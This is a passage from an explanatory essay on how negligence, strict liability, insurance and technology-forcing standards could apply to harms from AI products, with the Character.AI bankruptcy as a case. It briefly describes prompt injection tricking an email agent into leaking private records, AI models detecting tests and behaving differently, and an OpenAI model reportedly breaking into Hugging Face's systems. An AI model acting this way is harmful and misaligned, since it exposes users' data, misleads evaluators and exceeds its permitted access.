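Negligence gives A a reason to act if the court can recognise A's fix. But if A persuades the court that it is like B, it escapes liability and has no reason to act. Under strict liability, A gains nothing by pretending to be like B, since it would pay the $100 million anyway.

A court could in principle hold C negligent for not doing the research, since it costs $30 million and would prevent $80 million in harm. But a victim would have to prove what the research would have found, even though nobody did it.

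Strict liability compensates B's victims and makes B weigh the product's earnings against the harm, but it doesn't help B make the product safer. Whether strict liability is fair to B is a separate question from whether it gives B the right incentive.

### How carefully and how much

In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Shavell (1980) distinguished the care people take in an activity from how much of it they do. *Negligence and Insufficient Activity* gives the example of driving. A court can find a driver negligent for speeding, but it will not ask whether the trip was worth making. A careful driver therefore pays nothing for the accidents that careful driving still causes, and may drive too much.

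Suppose an AI agent causes $2.5 million in harm per million tasks, even with every reasonable precaution. The first million tasks are worth $5 million, the second million $4 million, and so on down to $1 million for the fifth. If the company collects the whole benefit, under a negligence rule it can run all five million tasks, for a benefit of $15 million and a harm of $12.5 million. Under strict liability it stops after three million, where the benefit is $12 million and the harm $7.5 million. Society's net gain rises from $2.5 million to $4.5 million.

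A court could try to reach the same result by applying a negligence rule, but it would need to know what each group of tasks was worth. The distinction matters most for failures with no complete fix, such as prompt injection, where limiting an agent's use may prevent more harm than any available improvement to the model.

American courts generally impose strict liability only on activities that are both very dangerous despite reasonable care and uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that the second condition is a mistake. A dangerous activity does more total harm if it is common, so its popularity is a poor reason for a more lenient rule. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would fail the second condition, and it might well fail the first too, since most conversations with chatbots are harmless.

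Shavell's original comparison is also limited because it assumes that running the courts costs nothing and that nobody minds taking risks, and it leaves out who ends up richer or poorer. Strict liability makes each case simpler but may lead to many more cases, so it is unclear which rule would cost less to run.

### The party that can prevent harm most cheaply

AI products often reach users through several companies, so strict liability needs a way to choose which of them pays. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed placing the loss on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that could avoid it most cheaply. In a later article, he and Jon Hirschoff suggested that courts ask which party is best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the answer, so that courts need not make the comparison themselves.

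Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to answer customers' emails. A software company built the agent on another company's model. Instructions hidden in emails sometimes trick it into sending out private records, with an expected harm of $1 million a year. (The figures are invented, and each precaution is considered alone.)

| Party | Precaution | Yearly cost | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to resist hidden instructions | $2 million | $300,000 |
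| Application builder | Require approval before records leave the shop | $50,000 | $800,000 |
| Deployer (the shop) | Give the agent access to fewer records | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| User (a shop assistant) | Check everything the agent does | $1.5 million | $900,000 |

The application builder is the cheapest avoider here, but the developer's training would also protect other applications built on its model. If 20 similar applications benefited equally, the training would prevent $6 million in harm for $2 million. An observer who looked at only one shop would therefore wrongly excuse the developer.

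Sharing the loss equally among the companies can leave each with too little reason to act, as with the five advertising networks. Making the builder bear the whole loss avoids this problem. The builder can then demand a safer model or a contract in which the developer shares the loss, but it may have little bargaining power. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies supply the models for more than 80 percent of deployments.

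Choosing the cheapest avoider still requires some judgement about who can prevent what. But a legislature can make that judgement once for a whole class of cases, which is easier than finding out what one company could have done in a particular incident. The legislature can also judge wrongly, particularly when the technology changes quickly.

### Objections to strict liability

Strict liability may drive a valuable product off the market. D withdraws its product even if users value it at $80 million on top of D's $40 million profit, in which case society should keep it. The usual reply is that D can raise its price, but to break even it would have to collect another $60 million, three-quarters of its users' benefit. It might manage that with a few large business customers, but is unlikely to with millions of people who use the product for free.

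Benefits to people who never buy the product are even harder to charge for. A chatbot that persuades someone to see a doctor may help their family too. In the earlier example of an email agent, the company kept only a fifth of the total benefit, so when it bore the whole loss, it chose a version that was too cautious. In theory, governments should pay companies for such benefits and still charge them for harm, but the benefits would be difficult to measure, and developers would overstate them.

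Users may also become careless if they know the developer will pay. Courts can reduce damages when a victim ignored a clear warning or switched off a safeguard. This works reasonably well for a business that gave an agent too much access, but poorly for a child or someone in a mental health crisis, who may be unable to take precautions. It doesn't help when the victim is a stranger whose photograph a user altered with Grok.

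Some harms never lead to a lawsuit because nobody can trace them. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, call this the "disappearing defendant" problem. If victims can trace only one harm in five to its source, the developer bears only 20 percent of the loss even under strict liability. A would still install its fix, but C would not start research and D would not withdraw. Courts could multiply damages by five in the cases they see, or legislators could require developers to keep records that make tracing easier. But large multiples can bankrupt a company over one case, and keeping records of conversations reduces privacy.

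The last objection is that companies will avoid looking for dangers, or hide what they find, because a plaintiff could use the findings against them. Moore's *The Economics of Cybersecurity* describes the same problem with hacking. Banks fear that disclosing fraud losses will frighten customers, and other businesses fear for their reputation and share price. Strict liability has an advantage over negligence here. In a negligence case, an internal report of a danger helps to prove that the company should have acted. Under strict liability, the company pays whether it knew or not, so it has good reason to find the danger first. It still has reason to keep the report private, since victims might use it to prove that the product caused their injuries.

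### Companies that cannot pay

A company is *judgment-proof* if it cannot pay the damages a court might award. Suppose A's $100 million in expected harm comes from a 10 percent chance of a $1 billion disaster, and its $10 million fix would cut that chance to 2 percent. If A has only $50 million, that is the most it can lose under strict liability, so its expected loss without the fix is 10 percent of $50 million, or $5 million. That is 5 percent of the expected harm, although A is legally liable for all of it. A skips the fix because it costs more than the $5 million A expects to lose without it.

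If A's assets are K million dollars, it installs the fix when

0.1 × K > 10 + 0.02 × (K − 10),

or when K is above 122.5. A company with less has too little to lose.

Shavell (1986) analysed this weakness in *The Judgment Proof Problem* and found that it affects negligence somewhat less. Under negligence, the company in the example would owe nothing for the remaining risk once it installed the fix, so it would install it if its assets exceeded $100 million. Negligence, which requires a diagnosis, can therefore work better for a poorly funded developer, provided the court gets the diagnosis right.

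Character.AI, which investors valued at $1 billion in 2023, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. It had more than $50 million in debt when it filed, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

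The lawsuits were probably not the main cause of Character.ai's bankruptcy. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company described its business in its filings as unsustainable even without its legal costs. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), it spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

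In early December, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the auction for the platform with a bid of over $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of this was cash. Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. Both sales need court approval, and *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) gives 7 and 8 December as the hearing dates.

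The two bids total just over $52 million. The company must first use that money to pay for the bankruptcy and repay any lenders with a claim on particular assets. Ordinary creditors, who normally include people with unsettled injury claims, share what is left. The court filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed did not explain how the company would treat the lawsuits. If a court had awarded several families $20 million each, the company could not have paid them all.

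*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) explains that the company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of existing claims. Such sales raise more money for creditors, because buyers pay less for a business that comes with lawsuits. But they also let the product continue without its past debts. The new owner will be responsible for its own conduct, but may be no better able to pay. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that an earlier $10 million bid came from a company formed a day before.

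The company's assets when it files for bankruptcy are also a poor measure of what its owners had to gain. In 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that Google had paid $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed Character.AI's technology and brought its founders back to Google. Much of the money went to shareholders. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI two months after the deal. Founders and investors who can take their money out before anyone sues have less reason to worry about lawsuits, although in this case Google was also a defendant.

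Character.AI is an imperfect example of the judgment-proof problem, since no court had ordered it to pay damages it could not afford. But it shows that a company whose chatbot had millions of users may have little money left to pay victims. A start-up that is losing money every month may also take risks that a profitable company would refuse.

### Compulsory insurance

Legislators could require every developer to insure itself against the harm it might do. In the example, A would have to buy $1 billion of coverage. If the insurer can check whether A has installed the fix, a fair premium is $20 million with it and $100 million without it. A has only $50 million, so it must install the fix to stay in business.

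If the insurer cannot check whether A has installed the fix, A gains nothing by installing it, so the insurer will expect A not to and will charge $100 million. A then has to close, although it could have run its product safely. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, concludes more generally that compulsory insurance improves precautions when insurers can observe them, weakens them when they cannot, and may exclude firms with few assets. Shavell adds that when insurers cannot observe precautions, requiring a minimum level of assets may be better. A company with $123 million would install the fix without anyone checking, but the requirement would keep out smaller companies, including ones with safer products.

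The usefulness of insurance depends on whether an insurer can tell a careful developer from a careless one. Courts and journalists face much the same problem, but an insurer can demand access before it sells a policy, and it loses money if it is wrong.

Insurers are not yet good at pricing AI risk. Trout and colleagues find that most of it is "silent", meaning that it falls under ordinary policies that were not priced for it. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only a fifth of businesses in another survey said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from their policies.

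Car insurers can set prices using decades of accident data. AI changes too fast for that, so Trout and colleagues want insurers to rely more on tests, including deliberate attacks on a customer's system. They think cover worth billions of dollars per business is achievable by 2030 if the industry cooperates. The lead author works for an AI insurance company and several co-authors work for insurers, so they stand to gain from a larger market, but they are frank about its weaknesses.

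A fault in a popular model could also cause losses at thousands of insured businesses on the same day, whereas a house fire in one city doesn't cause fires in others. For the worst disasters, Trout and colleagues suggest a fund shared by the leading developers, bonds whose buyers lose money if a catastrophe happens, or government support. American nuclear operators already share some of their risk. Each must carry insurance and contribute to a common pool after a serious accident, and the law limits their total liability. Such a limit makes insurance possible but leaves the public to bear part of the worst losses, which brings back some of the original incentive problem.

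### Standards beyond current practice

A regulator can also require a result that nobody has yet achieved and let companies work out how to reach it. Economists call this a *technology-forcing standard*. The best-known example is the American Clean Air Act of 1970, which required carmakers to cut emissions of carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by 90 percent in 1975 models, and nitrogen oxides by 90 percent in 1976 models. Congress chose the limits to protect health, without first establishing that carmakers could meet them.

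The carmakers said they could not comply with the bill, and Lee Iacocca of Ford warned that it could stop car production in 1975. Their claim was open to doubt because in 1969 the Justice Department had accused the leading carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, a case they settled without admitting guilt.

The act let carmakers ask for a one-year delay, but they had to show that they had made every good-faith effort and that effective technology was unavailable. These requirements covered both possible causes of failure, so a company that had not tried could not rely on the lack of effective technology as an excuse.

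In 1972 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) refused carmakers' request to delay new emissions limits. A federal appeals court sent the decision back the next year, in *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus*, reasoning that wrongly refusing a delay could badly damage the economy, while wrongly granting one would add only a little pollution. The EPA then allowed the delay but set weaker interim limits. The EPA and Congress later postponed the final limits several more times.

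| Pollutant | Original limit (grams per mile) | Original model year | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | In force from 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | In force from 1981, with waivers for some cars |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | Relaxed to 1.0 from 1981; 0.4 phased in from 1994 |

Even the weaker limits led to rapid change. General Motors had told regulators that production might halt if it had to fit all its 1975 cars with catalytic converters, which turn much of the pollution in exhaust into less harmful gases. It then fitted them to nearly all of those cars.

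Honda provided a useful comparison. By the end of 1972, EPA tests had shown that its new engine could meet the 1975 limits without a converter. Honda then adapted its design to a large Chevrolet, which also met those limits in an EPA test in 1973. This gave American carmakers less reason to object that Honda made small cars. However, a few test cars do not prove that a company could make millions of them within two years, and Honda's engine did not meet the original limit for nitrogen oxides.

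The carmakers were therefore partly right about the dates but wrong about what they could eventually do. Like Developer C, they needed time, and without the law they might not have used it. The delays support Kleit's warning about companies that expect a waiver at the deadline. A charge for each car over the limit would be a more believable threat. Congress adopted a similar charge for heavy trucks in 1977, under which manufacturers that missed a limit could pay a penalty and keep selling.

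A comparable rule for AI might set a date by which getting a model's help with a biological weapon must cost at least a stated amount. FAR.AI's tests show that this cost can be estimated. But an exhaust limit is easier to measure and much harder to misunderstand, and companies still cheated. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. AI models can also detect tests, without being designed to, so a regulator would need to check how they behave in ordinary use. A deadline for completely fixing prompt injection, for example, would be riskier than the limits on cars, because the carmakers at least had promising prototypes.

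### Proposed liability rules and shields

Several proposals would make AI developers bear more of the loss. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let victims sue over defective designs and inadequate warnings. Durbin argued that companies would then put safety first. The act would settle whether a chatbot is a product, but design claims would still raise the question of what the developer could have done. The main objection is that lawsuits would burden smaller developers most because they can least afford lawyers.

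A bill introduced in Rhode Island in 2025 went further, proposing strict liability for certain injuries to people who were not using the AI system. Limiting the rule to non-users addresses the objection that the injured person may have used the system carelessly or agreed to the risk. But it would exclude most of the families suing chatbot companies, because their children were users.

*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, an online forum post, proposes holding whoever runs a model liable as if they had done what the model did. Anthropic would answer for Claude, and Google for any open-weight model it chose to run. The post responded to an incident in which an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The proposal covers criminal as well as civil liability, which several commenters thought excessive. One said that a dog's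 owner should pay the medical bills when it bites someone, but should not be treated as if he had bitten the victim. Others warned that companies would become far too cautious, or would put a risky model in a subsidiary with few assets. Another thought developers would publish their models' weights so that someone else carried the risk. The post's author replied that business customers would rather pay for Claude and let Anthropic take the risk, which is plausible for businesses but not for criminals.

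None of these rules does much about a disaster so large that no company could pay for it. In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts award extra damages for smaller harms that came close to being much worse, so that the developer would pay for part of the catastrophic risk while it still had money. But a jury would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened, and experts disagree widely about such risks.

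In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for victims to prove fault and causation. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because no agreement was in sight. Technology companies had complained about too many overlapping rules. Axel Voss, who was responsible for the proposal in the European Parliament, objected that without it victims would face a different law in each country.

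The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would instead shield developers from some lawsuits over errors when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their systems, provided the developers publish details of how the systems work and where they fail. Lummis argued that professionals should remain responsible for the advice they give. That follows Calabresi's principle when a doctor can easily check the system's answer, but fits it poorly when the doctor cannot see the fault, because the patient would then have no claim against the one company able to correct it.

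A 2025 California bill, SB 813, proposed some legal protection for developers if a state-approved private body had certified their models. Supporters expected specialists to write better standards than legislators and to update them faster. Opponents feared that developers would choose the most lenient certifier. A certified company would also have less reason to fix a danger that the standard had missed, even if it could do so cheaply.

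Legal protection can be much narrower. Riana Pfefferkorn wants a safe harbour for tests of image models that would leave developers liable for harm to the public. This would remove a reason to avoid investigating without reducing the developer's share of the loss.
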